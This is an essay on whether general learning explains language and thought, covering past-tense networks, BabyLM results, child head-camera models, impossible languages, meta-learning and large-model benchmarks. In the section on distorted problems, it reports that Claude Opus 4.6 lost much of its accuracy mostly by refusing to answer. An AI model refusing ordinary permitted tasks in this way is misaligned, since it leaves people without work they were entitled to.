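Many children say *went* at first, then start saying *goed*, and later return to *went*. Linguists took this as a sign that children discover a rule ("add *-ed*") and apply it too widely. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that went through the same stages without any explicit rule. It had 460 input units for the sounds of a verb, 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense, and no hidden layer. Training adjusted the links between units whenever an output unit was wrong. They trained the network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, then added 410 more, of which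 334 were regular. The links that produced *-ed* soon grew so strong that the network added *-ed* to irregular verbs it had already mastered. Further training removed most of these errors.

In a long 1988 critique, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince pointed out that the errors appeared because the share of regular verbs in the training jumped from 20 to 80 per cent, and that children's vocabularies show no such jump when they start to say *goed*. The network also got about a third of new regular verbs wrong, sometimes bizarrely, such as *membled* for the past tense of *mail*. Because it received only sounds, it couldn't produce both *rang* for *ring* and *wrung* for *wring*. And it could have learned to form the past tense by reversing the sounds of the verb, which no human language does. Pinker concluded that people store irregular verbs in an associative memory and use a rule for the rest, so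 he conceded that the associationists were partly right.

Most of these faults were specific to that network. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a network with hidden layers on about 4,000 verbs. It took in and produced verbs one sound at a time, and got about 99 per cent of new regular verbs right. But a year later Maria Corkery and colleagues found that copies of this network with different random starting weights gave different answers for invented verbs. Even the average of their answers matched people's choices less well than an older model based on rules.

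*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) compared small language models with people on invented verbs such as *veed*, whose past tense might be *ved*, *veeded* or *vode*. The models' agreement with people didn't change over the first 10 to 50 million words of training, then rose fairly steadily. A network can learn to form the past tense of a new verb without a built-in rule, but researchers still dispute whether it does so the way people do.

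### A million years of listening

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that people learn their language from 10 to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions. A child who heard 10 million words a year would need a million years to hear 10 trillion. The fluency of large models is therefore little evidence of whether a child's experience is enough to learn a language.

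An experiment with a child's share of data is more informative. If a network without built-in grammar learned English syntax from 50 million words, that would prove that the data are enough for at least one general learner, though not that children learn the same way. A failure would prove less, because another general learner might succeed with the same data.

### The BabyLM Challenge

Since 2023 an international group of researchers has run a yearly competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words (the Strict track) or 10 million (Strict-Small). A little over a quarter of the text the organisers supply comes from transcripts of conversations with children, and the rest includes film subtitles, children's books and simple encyclopedia articles. Teams may use other texts if they stay within the limit.

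The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and people score close to 90. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) collected the scores of leading entries from the first three rounds.

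| Round | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 80% | 85% |
| 2024 | 81% or 71% | 86% |
| 2025 | 71% | 77% |

GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, has two reported figures when trained on 10 million words. The lower is close to the 71.7 per cent that *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) lists for a version released by the organisers.

The apparent decline in 2025 probably owes a lot to a rule change. The first two rounds set no limit on how many times a model could go through the same text. Since 2025 the limit has been about ten passes, because the organisers considered hundreds of repetitions unrealistic for a child. Ten passes through 100 million words is still a billion words, which would take a century to hear at 10 million words a year. In the 2025 Strict track, the best new entry averaged 58.4 on language tasks, against 63.0 for the best version of GPT-BERT retrained under the new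 limit.

The fourth round is under way. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese, and scheduled the workshop for late October 2026. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score posted in the Strict track by 6 May was 80.75 per cent.

Changes to the network or to what it has to predict have helped most. GPT-BERT, for example, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. The 2025 winner on language tasks in Strict-Small mostly hid the words that the model was worst at predicting. The most popular idea, presenting easy text before hard text as parents might, has not helped consistently.

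In the multilingual track, *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) gained 11 points over its baseline with a larger model, a vocabulary of single characters, and texts that a large language model had summarised and translated. This is useful engineering but weak evidence about children, because the model that prepared the texts had learned from far more language than any child hears.

### Questions that children get right

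BLiMP mostly tests common constructions, but the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about rare ones, such as "Is the man who is tall happy?" To form this question, a child has to move the verb of the main clause rather than the first verb.

In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained two kinds of network on 9.6 million words from transcripts of conversations with children. A transformer favoured the correct rule in 26 per cent of the test questions, and an older type of network in 15 per cent. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got three- to five-year-olds to ask questions of this kind. The children made many mistakes, but never the one that moving the first verb would produce.

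More text doesn't seem to solve the problem. Xiulin Yang and colleagues reported in 2026 that small models were hardly better than chance at forming questions, whether they had trained on 10 million words or 50 million. Children have heard about 50 million words by age five, when their grammar is much like an adult's.

This is the best evidence in this area that children have a bias these networks lack, but it doesn't show that the bias is specific to grammar. The networks received only strings of words, while a child who asks about a tall man usually knows who he is and what the question is about. That knowledge might make it easier to treat "the man who is tall" as a unit.

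Bazin and colleagues similarly conclude that small language models have not refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, although some researchers claim they have, and that the models' failures don't prove that children need an innate grammar. They also argue that children and networks must learn differently, because talk to children often helps a network no more than other text does. In one comparison, models trained on 4.3 million words scored 61 per cent on BLiMP whether the words came from children's conversations or Wikipedia. However, Yang and colleagues found that text chosen to resemble a child's experience worked better than Wikipedia. Transcripts also leave out the gestures and visible objects that may make talk useful to a child.

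### Through one child's eyes

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues restored some of that missing information. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that an Australian boy wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1 per cent of his waking life and supplied some 600,000 images and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

Their network turned each image and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training made the two lists more alike if the image and utterance came from the same moment, and less alike if they didn't. This is close to Hume's association by contiguity, plus error correction and a network that can detect visual patterns.

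The researchers then gave the network a word and four pictures from the boy's recordings. Across 22 words, it chose the right picture 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When they scrambled the pairings of images and utterances before training, accuracy fell to 27 per cent, so the network had learned from which images and utterances occurred together. With new pictures of objects on plain backgrounds, its accuracy was only 35 per cent.

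This shows that a learner can connect some words with things without innate assumptions about what words mean. But the words mostly named visible objects, and transcripts had already divided the speech into words. Infants can find some word boundaries from the statistics of speech, but the network didn't have to. The result also doesn't show whether a network could learn words such as *not*, *if* or *think*, which don't name anything visible.

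In 2025 Vong and Lake extended the work to more than 500 hours of recordings from three children, using automatic transcripts. Several network designs learned links between words and objects from each child's recordings, so the first result was not unique to one boy. Bria Long and colleagues assembled a similar collection of nearly 500 hours. Models trained on it improved with more video but generally did worse than models trained on carefully selected data, especially in vision. These networks also receive only the results of a child's choices about where to look and what to pick up, and make no such choices themselves.

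### Languages nobody speaks

In 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull raised an objection similar to Pinker and Prince's about reversed verbs. They wrote in the *New York Times* that language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally easily. If so, the models could not explain why human languages have the grammars they do.

Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in 2024. They altered the BabyLM texts to create languages that people presumably couldn't learn in the normal way, then trained GPT-2, a small model, on each. In some, the words of every sentence were in random order or in an order set by a fixed scheme. In another, the marker that belongs on a verb came four words later, so a speaker would have to count. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. GPT-2 learned ordinary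 English more efficiently than the altered versions, and learned the randomly ordered ones least efficiently.

Later experiments have had mixed results. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again reports that models learn natural and impossible languages with different efficiency. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) applied Kallini's method to more languages and more kinds of alteration, and found that GPT-2 learned the impossible versions as easily as the real ones, and sometimes more easily. The results of *Anything Goes?* (2025) fall in between. GPT-2 largely distinguished each real language from its own shuffled versions, but it did not cleanly separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones.

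Part of the conflict comes from the choice of impossible languages. Random word order destroys information, so any learner would find it harder. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that difficulty with such languages proves nothing, and that the models' success with other impossible languages shows that they don't learn as people do. Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that Kallini and colleagues had not compared impossible rules with rules based on phrases, the comparison Chomsky cares about. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls Kallini and colleagues' ranking of impossible languages arbitrary.

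These criticisms are persuasive. A fixed shuffle keeps the information but moves related words apart, which makes the language harder to learn for a model that relies heavily on nearby words. Human languages tend to keep related words together, so this reliance favors them, but it is a much weaker bias than a preference for phrase structure. Models do not learn *all* languages equally easily, but they also do not share human limits in general.

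The evidence about humans is limited too, because nobody can raise a child on an impossible language. In 2003, Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German-speaking adults real and invented rules of foreign grammar. The adults could learn both, but activity in Broca's area, a region involved in language, increased as their skill improved only for the real rules.

The debate over impossible languages is about why human languages resemble one another. It doesn't decide whether general learning is sufficient, because a network that could learn every impossible language might still learn all the human ones. An associationist would have to explain the resemblance by something other than the learning rule, such as limits on memory or the need to be understood.

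### Practising generalisation

Ordinary training often fails to make a network systematic, even when the data is perfectly systematic. Meta-learning addresses this by training a network slowly across many small tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. Lake and Baroni's 2023 experiment is the best-known test of whether this can answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity.

They gave people invented instructions and the coloured circles that went with them. The examples included these:

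| Instruction | Circles |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| lug | blue |
| wif | green |
| zup | yellow |
| dax fep | red, red, red |
| lug blicket wif | blue, green, blue |
| dax kiki lug | blue, red |

*Fep* means "three times", *blicket* puts the first item on both sides of the second, and *kiki* reverses their order. Someone who has learned these rules can work out that "zup fep kiki lug" means blue, yellow, yellow, yellow, without having seen *zup* in any combination. The 25 participants gave the correct sequence 81 per cent of the time.

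Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer on 100,000 such tasks. The words changed meaning from one task to the next, so remembering what *fep* had meant before did not help. To do well, the network had to learn to work out meanings from each task's examples. In the test, it received the same examples as the people, with its connection weights fixed, and got 82 per cent right. It also made some of the same kinds of mistake, such as putting colours in the order of the words after *kiki*, but this is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had included such mistakes in its training.

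The method clearly failed on other tests, where networks trained with it could not produce sequences longer than those they had practised or handle new kinds of sentence structure.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) argues that even the successes are narrower than they look. Of the 200 validation tasks, 179 used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training, if we ignore which word stood for which operation. A network could have remembered those combinations and used the examples only to learn which word stood for which operation. The other 21 tasks are a much better test of new combinations.

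Woydt and colleagues also ran the trained network ten times on each question and examined its mistakes. In its three worst tasks it got 41, 52 and 54 per cent right. In the worst, one word meant "twice" and another meant "three times". The only example of the doubling word showed a colour tripled and then doubled, which gave six circles. Other examples showed what the tripling word meant, so a careful reader could work out that the doubling word meant "twice", but the network often treated it as another "three times".

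In another task, the network grouped words incorrectly when *around* (the equivalent of *blicket*) appeared with other operations. It also answered instructions with the same structure inconsistently, in ways that no single misunderstood rule would explain. Woydt and colleagues consider the inconsistency the more serious fault, because a learner with a wrong rule should at least apply it consistently. They add that the network could accept at most ten words and produce at most eight colours, which leaves little room to test longer combinations.

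Choosing the worst tasks makes the network look less capable than it is, and some of the instructions were ambiguous. People got about a fifth of the answers wrong too. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, argue that meta-learning networks match the variety of people's answers better than purely symbolic models do. Still, the overlap with training is a strong objection to any claim that the network can combine rules in general. The experiment shows that practice can produce much systematic behaviour in a network with no built-in symbol system, but not that the network can discover new kinds of rule, an ability that Fodor and Pylyshyn's critics would also like to explain.

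Children don't practice on 100,000 puzzles with neatly arranged examples, although daily life does give them many new words and instructions. In 2025 Wentao Wang and colleagues showed how ordinary language could provide some of this practice. For each of many words, they took sentences addressed to children that contained the word, replaced it with a placeholder, and trained a network to produce another suitable sentence after seeing a few examples. The network could then learn to use a new word from one or a few sentences about as well as a large model trained on far more text. This suggests that a learner can acquire the skill of fast word learning from a child's share of language. But the researchers grouped the sentences for each word together, while a child may hear them days apart.

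### Building in a bias for relations

Designers can also build a bias into the network. In a transformer, each word collects information from earlier words, normally features such as their meaning. Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, added units that collect the result of comparing two words, along with a tag identifying where the information came from. For instance, the choice between "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks" depends on whether the noun and verb match in number, not on what dogs are like.

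When trained on 10 million words, these networks did better on BLiMP than comparable standard transformers. The gains were largest for subject-verb agreement and for limits on which phrases a question word can move out of. A version trained on 100 million words ranked sixth of 55 in the 2026 Strict track at the time of writing. Giving the comparing units a larger share of the network did not improve results further.

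Brasoveanu and colleagues cite Marcus's 1999 experiment as evidence that babies have such a bias, but large replications have failed, so this support is now weak. The networks' results don't depend on that experiment. They show that a small built-in preference can help a network learn more from limited data, and this preference isn't specific to language.

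## What large AI models can and cannot do

Large language models show how far a general learning rule can go with plentiful computing power and far more words than any child hears.

### How companies train a large model

Training starts with predicting the next word. The model reads some text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose that after "salt and" it gives *pepper* 0.6, *vinegar* 0.3, and all other words a combined 0.1. If the text continues with *vinegar*, training raises that word's score in proportion to 1 − 0.3, or 0.7, and lowers the score of *pepper* in proportion to 0.6. Each change is proportional to the outcome (1 for the word that came, 0 for the others) minus the predicted probability. This difference is the prediction error of the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Backpropagation then divides these errors among the model's connections.

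Rothschild matches this stage to Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns what to expect. Rescorla made the same connection in 1988, when he called the error-correction rule used in neural networks virtually identical to the one he and Wagner had proposed for conditioning.

After further training to follow instructions, the model practises on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. This is reinforcement learning, the counterpart of Thorndike's Law of Effect. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice, earning 1 for each success and 0 for each failure, for an average reward of 0.25. One common method makes every word in the two successful attempts more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25, and every word in the six failures less likely, in proportion to 0.25. The reward minus the average is again a prediction error. A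 successful attempt may include bad steps, which also become more likely, but over many problems bad steps lead to failure more often than good ones do.

Reward can only strengthen what a learner already does now and then. A model that wrote random words would never solve an equation, so there would be nothing to reward, just as a simulated chimpanzee that acts at random almost never cracks a nut. Training a model to predict human text solves this problem, because a model that has read millions of worked solutions will sometimes produce a good one.

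Researchers disagree about whether the second stage also creates new abilities. A model that solves a problem only 10 per cent of the time has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of solving it at least once in 20 attempts, so reward might only make an existing ability reliable. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without this training, allowing both to write the same amount of text. On an older set of mathematics problems, the models without it did about as well if they had enough attempts, but they did worse on newer competition problems and moderately hard puzzles. Practice with rewards therefore seems to do more than make existing abilities more reliable, although the models may have seen the older problems in their training data.

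### Research mathematics and unfamiliar games

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest problems, in Tier 4, are meant to challenge professional mathematicians. When the 50 Tier 4 problems came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

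The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI, the research group behind the test, found errors in 42 per cent of the whole collection and published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026). The correction makes little difference to the comparison, because even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the best model of 2025 would have solved only about 9 per cent of the rest. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, but Epoch kept some back, and a model that misses only about one problem in the whole set must have solved nearly all of the withheld ones too.

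In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can verify, but OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors.

ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to everyday learning. It puts players into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. When the test was released in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50 per cent, according to a revised version of the paper *ARC-AGI-3* by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under one set of conditions and 99.9 per cent under another, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

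The difference lies in the harness, the software that connects a model to a game. The foundation's Standard harness treats models from every company alike, so its 62.7 per cent is the figure to compare with earlier ones. The second harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage which text stays in the model's context. A long game produces a great deal of text, and old text can make a model perform worse. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) gave models several unrelated problems in a row. All five openly available models did worse on the last problem than when they were given such a problem alone. In the models whose internals the researchers could examine, the middle and late layers still gave 10 to 16.5 per cent of their attention to the earlier problems. The leading commercial models held up better.

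Astra's connection weights are presumably the same with either harness, and they don't change during a game. Gradient descent can therefore produce a system that works out the rules of a new game from its input alone. Critics of neural networks did not expect in-context learning on this scale. The extra 37 points came from memory management that engineers designed, whereas human players manage their own memory. Companies may also have trained their models on similar games since March, so some of the improvement could come from practice.

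### Common answers and rare ones

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues examined how training to predict the next word might affect a model's performance. They tested models on simple tasks with exact rules, such as decoding a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A model that has learned which words usually follow which should do better when the answer is a likely sentence, whereas a program that follows the rule decodes likely and unlikely sentences equally well.

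For example, suppose the model's decoding favours the correct word over a similar one by 20 to 1, but the similar word is 100 times as common in that position. If the model combines the two kinds of evidence, it will favour the wrong word by 5 to 1. Combining evidence in this way helps when a person or a model reads a smudged letter, because the most likely word is usually right.

The models did show this pattern. McCoy, Yao and colleagues then tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It decoded 92 per cent of the messages with the most probable answers but 47 per cent of those with the least probable. The frequency of the *task* affected o1 much less than it had affected earlier models. Those models were good at making acronyms from the first letters of words and bad at making them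 from the second letters, while o1 scored 100 per cent with first letters and 99.9 per cent with second letters. But when the researchers made sorting harder by starting every word with *i*, o1 was better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

Nobody seems to have repeated these tests on models from 2025 or 2026. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of trick questions whose usual answer is wrong, provides some indirect evidence. On questions that depend on an unstated physical constraint, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73 per cent and the much older GPT-4o mini scored 0. On questions about negations and exceptions, GPT-5.4 scored 47 per cent even with extended reasoning, and GPT-4o mini scored 73. All these scores are close to multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each category has few questions, so GPT-4o mini's higher score on negations and exceptions could be due to chance.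 Overall, newer models can still give the usual wrong answer, though usually less often.

### Changed numbers and false premises

In a related test in 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics, into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Models did worse on the new versions, called GSM-Symbolic, and much worse if a problem also contained an irrelevant remark, for example that five of the kiwi fruit to be counted were smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reports that the largest drop in performance from one such remark was 65 per cent.

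Changing only the names and numbers in a problem now lowers models' accuracy only slightly. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models or model settings on the original problems and on GSM-Symbolic, and found an average drop of 2.4 percentage points. Newer models are not always less affected. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 lost 1.3 points and its successor, GPT-5.1, lost 5.2.

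Singh and colleagues also rewrote the stories around the problems while keeping the numbers and answers, and scores on GSM-Symbolic fell by an average of 8.3 points. However, they filtered out many of the variants on which three other models agreed, which left a harder set. Some variants may also be faulty. In one that they present as often harder, Priya "spent $1100", bought four fruit baskets at 25 cents each, and kept 1 per cent of her money as change. The question is how many vegetable baskets she bought at a dollar each. The intended answer seems to be 1,088, which assumes she started with $1,100, but if she literally spent $1,100, the answer is 1,099.

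Some variants had a number changed by mistake, and models still gave the answer to the original problem, which is better evidence of memorisation. The drop was also about 5 per cent on a test from 2022, close to zero on one from 2024 and absent on one from late 2025. This trend would be expected if models had memorised the older material, but the three tests cover different subjects, which might also explain it.

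Leading models from 2026 also cope well with stranger changes. Golikov and colleagues distorted competition problems in 13 ways, such as reversing words or writing the text in a zigzag, and told the models how to undo nearly every distortion. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 52 per cent, mostly because it refused to answer, while some openly available models lost around half their accuracy through actual failures rather than refusals. Gemini did much better when the zigzag ran across the page (99 per cent) than up and down (65 per cent), so it seems to depend somewhat on the usual direction of reading. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of altered olympiad problems on which frontier models lose accuracy, but selected examples can't show how common such failures are.

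Models have more trouble noticing that a question makes no sense. Golsefid tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on school problems with an impossible premise, and all of them tended to calculate an answer instead of objecting. The weakness persists in GPT-5.6, which got 96 per cent of scientific tasks right in their normal form in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) but scored 31 points lower when the tasks contained an invalid premise. The rarity of such questions could explain this, since nearly every textbook problem has an answer. Children make the same mistake. When French researchers asked schoolchildren around 1980 for the age of a ship's captain who had 26 sheep and 10 goats on board, most calculated an age from the numbers.

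### Long puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues, who also work at Apple, started a louder dispute in June 2025. They gave reasoning models puzzles that can grow to any size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) summarises their finding that models handled small towers but deteriorated sharply beyond about eight disks. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were allowed to write much more. Giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned to solve such problems in general.

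*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replies that a long solution doesn't make a problem hard. The Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, but each move follows from a simple rule. When several models were asked for a short program that prints the solution, nearly all the answers were correct. The paper calls this test preliminary but doesn't mention one of its weaknesses. The Tower of Hanoi program appears in many textbooks, so a system that learns frequent patterns would be especially good at reproducing it.

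Other critics noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible, because six or more pairs can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three.

Small slips also explain part of the collapse. If a model makes one mistake in every 1,000 moves, it completes eight disks (255 moves) 77 per cent of the time, ten disks 36 per cent of the time and twelve disks only 2 per cent of the time. A person working by hand would have the same difficulty. But slips don't explain why a model would stop trying, and that behaviour has appeared again. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5 five puzzles of each type at each level of difficulty. The table shows how many it solved and, in brackets, the average number of tokens (words or parts of words) it wrote.

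| Puzzle | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 5 (2,319) | 5 (5,098) | 5 (13,840) | 0 (40,030) |
| Mosaic | 5 (1,206) | 5 (3,708) | 4 (21,926) | 0 (8,904) |
| Galaxies | 5 (8,991) | 2 (21,186) | 0 (17,833) | 0 (5,402) |
| Solo | 5 (1,271) | 0 (798) | 5 (7,250) | 4 (17,960) |

GPT-5 wrote less on the hard versions of Mosaic and Galaxies, but it kept working on Keen and still failed. Its results on Solo, a form of sudoku, make no sense as a measure of difficulty, and something about the easy set may have misled it. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi and similar puzzles in models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so the limit still existed in models from late 2025. Nobody appears to have published the same tests on GPT-6 Astra, but its results on ARC-AGI-3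 suggest that it would at least get to harder puzzles before failing.

### Logic and belief

A symbol system should judge an argument by its form. People often don't. "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds fine, but "all insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, so mice are insects" has the same form and is obviously wrong. In 1983 Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard measured how often people accepted such arguments:

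| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones in both columns, so logic affected their answers. But they accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

Content also affects how language models reason. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that models judged arguments like these partly by whether the conclusion was true. Some models, like people, also did better on Wason's card task when the rule was realistic. Griffiths and colleagues take this as a reason not to hold networks to a standard of pure logic that humans fail to meet. Those models are now old, and it is unclear how strong the effect is in newer models trained on many problems with checkable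 answers.

The mistakes that people and models share fit the associationist view that both start from learned expectations and approximate logic with effort. But they don't prove it, because the models could have copied these mistakes from the human-written text they learned from.

### Are these systems associative learners?

Rothschild argues that the success of these systems supports a modest form of associationism. He bases this on the many different problems that engineers have turned into the same one, in which a network makes a guess, compares it with a target and changes its connections slightly to reduce the error. With text, the target is the next word. To train an image generator, engineers add random noise to a picture and have the network predict the noise. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new picture appears. A chess program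 learns to predict how promising a position is, using its own later estimates as targets, as in temporal-difference learning.

Almost any problem can be described as error correction, so the description alone means little. Rothschild finds it significant that networks do learn from problems posed this way, which nobody could have known in advance. They sometimes fail, as when deep networks are trained on many objects obeying Newton's laws and still don't recover the laws. He also thinks this approach is more uniform than the Bayesian one. Bayesians say that all learning updates probabilities, but they usually need to supply a new set of hypotheses for each subject, while gradient descent is the same procedure for pictures, chess and grammar.

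This removes an old argument against associationism, that associative learning is too weak in principle to produce structured thought. It also removes an argument for innate ideas, going back to Plato, that no theory of learning could work without them. Rothschild doesn't claim that people learn this way. His conclusion is conditional on AI systems being good models of human learning, a question he leaves to experiments.

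The first of his three limits on the conclusion is that training produces something that is not itself associative. Training slowly changes a network's connections, but the resulting system can follow an argument or learn a game while those connections stay fixed, and this looks more like reasoning than conditioning. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks are trying to find out how they do this.

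Rothschild's second limit is that architecture matters. Networks for vision became practical when their designers made them process every small patch of an image in the same way. Transformers have attention, which lets the content of one word determine which other words the network draws information from. To interpret *it* in "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", the network has to use information from *trophy*, but if *big* becomes *small*, it has to use information from *case*. A fixed link between *it* and *trophy* could not handle both sentences. Griffiths and colleagues compare attention to the way a symbolic computer looks up an address in its memory. Hume's and Pavlov's accounts of association included no such mechanism. Engineers built it into transformers, although training determines what a transformer attends to.

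The third limit is that none of this rules out innate biases for particular subjects, such as objects or number.

Large models learn by an associative rule, but much of what they have learned is too structured to count as an association if an association is only a link between two states. This supports associationism more than Fodor and Pylyshyn would have predicted, but less than Hume or Skinner would have hoped.

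Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, rejects the comparison with animals. In a 2025 interview that Rothschild quotes, Sutton said, "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature." Supervised learning means learning from examples that come with the right answer, and Sutton pointed out that squirrels learn all about the world without going to school. Rothschild agrees that animals aren't given ready-made answers, but replies that they get answers from experience. An animal that expects food after a tone soon finds out whether it was right, and dopamine signals resemble the error signals it would need to learn this way.

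The reply works for learning what to expect, but less well for learning what to do. When a language model predicts the next line of a proof, its target is the line a competent person wrote, so it is shown the right action, whereas a squirrel finds out only what its own action led to. Sutton's objection therefore applies mainly to the first stage of training, and much less to the second, in which the model tries things and gets a reward. Humans can also see and copy other people's skilled actions, so next-word prediction resembles a child's learning more than a squirrel's.

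### Data made by symbol users

Griffiths and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that networks show humanlike abilities with symbols only after training on data that symbol systems produced. People who use grammar, logic and mathematical notation wrote the text that the models learn from. The models also train on computer code, which is a symbol system by design, and in the second stage of training, symbolic programs check their answers.

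Their own solution is to separate the problem a mind has to solve from the process it uses to solve it. Symbols may be the best description of the problem, since anyone who learns English or algebra has to master a system with discrete parts and rules. The process could still be a network that only approximates those rules, which would explain why both people and models reason well in general but slip when the content is misleading.

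Language models learn from data produced by people who already use symbols, which weakens the case for associationism more for the species as a whole than for an individual child. A child also grows up among people who talk, count and argue, and so has access to this kind of data, though far less of it than a language model gets. But the first people to use language had nobody to learn it from. The deaf children in Nicaragua who developed a new sign language without adults to learn it from are closer to that situation than any AI system has been. A fairer test would be to give a general learner only sights, sounds and the results of its own actions, and see whether it develops symbols. Networks trained on video from children's head cameras come nearest to this, but the recordings include adult speech, and Griffiths and colleagues report that these networks don't yet have strong symbolic abilities.

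## What is found inside trained networks

When a language model works out the rules of a new game, its connection weights stay fixed, so the mechanism it uses must already be in those weights. That mechanism could be a vast store of associations or something closer to a symbol system, and behaviour alone can't show which because both can give the same answers. But researchers can record every unit in an artificial network and change any of them, which nobody can do with a brain.

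### Editing a network's activity

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that every layer updates. Finding some information in a vector doesn't prove that the network uses it, just as activity in a brain region doesn't prove that a task depends on that region. A stronger test is to change the vector and see what happens to the output.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, gave a network short programs with lines such as b = 8, q = b and z = q, and asked it for the value of z. To find where the network carried the 8, they also ran it on a copy with a different number, say 3, and replaced one vector in the original run with the matching vector from the second run. If the answer changes from 8 to 3, that vector carries the value at that point. Repeating this for every layer and position reveals the route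 the number takes.

Researchers call this method patching. It shows that a part of the network can change the answer. To test whether the network needs that part, they often also switch it off, which is called ablation. Both methods can mislead. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that they could often rewrite a fact by editing layers other than the ones where patching suggested the network stored it.

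### Facts as links

Some of what researchers find is associative in the simplest sense. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) gives an example in which the key "Paris" retrieves the value "Eiffel Tower". The simplest such memory is a grid of connection strengths. Storing a pair means multiplying every number in the key by every number in the value and adding the products to the grid.

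Suppose the key for Paris is (1, 0) and the key for Lyon is (0.6, 0.8). Their overlap is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8, or 0.6. The key for Paris retrieves the Eiffel Tower at full strength, plus 0.6 times whatever the grid holds for Lyon. This overlap lets the network apply what it learned about one city to a similar one, but it also makes it confuse the two.

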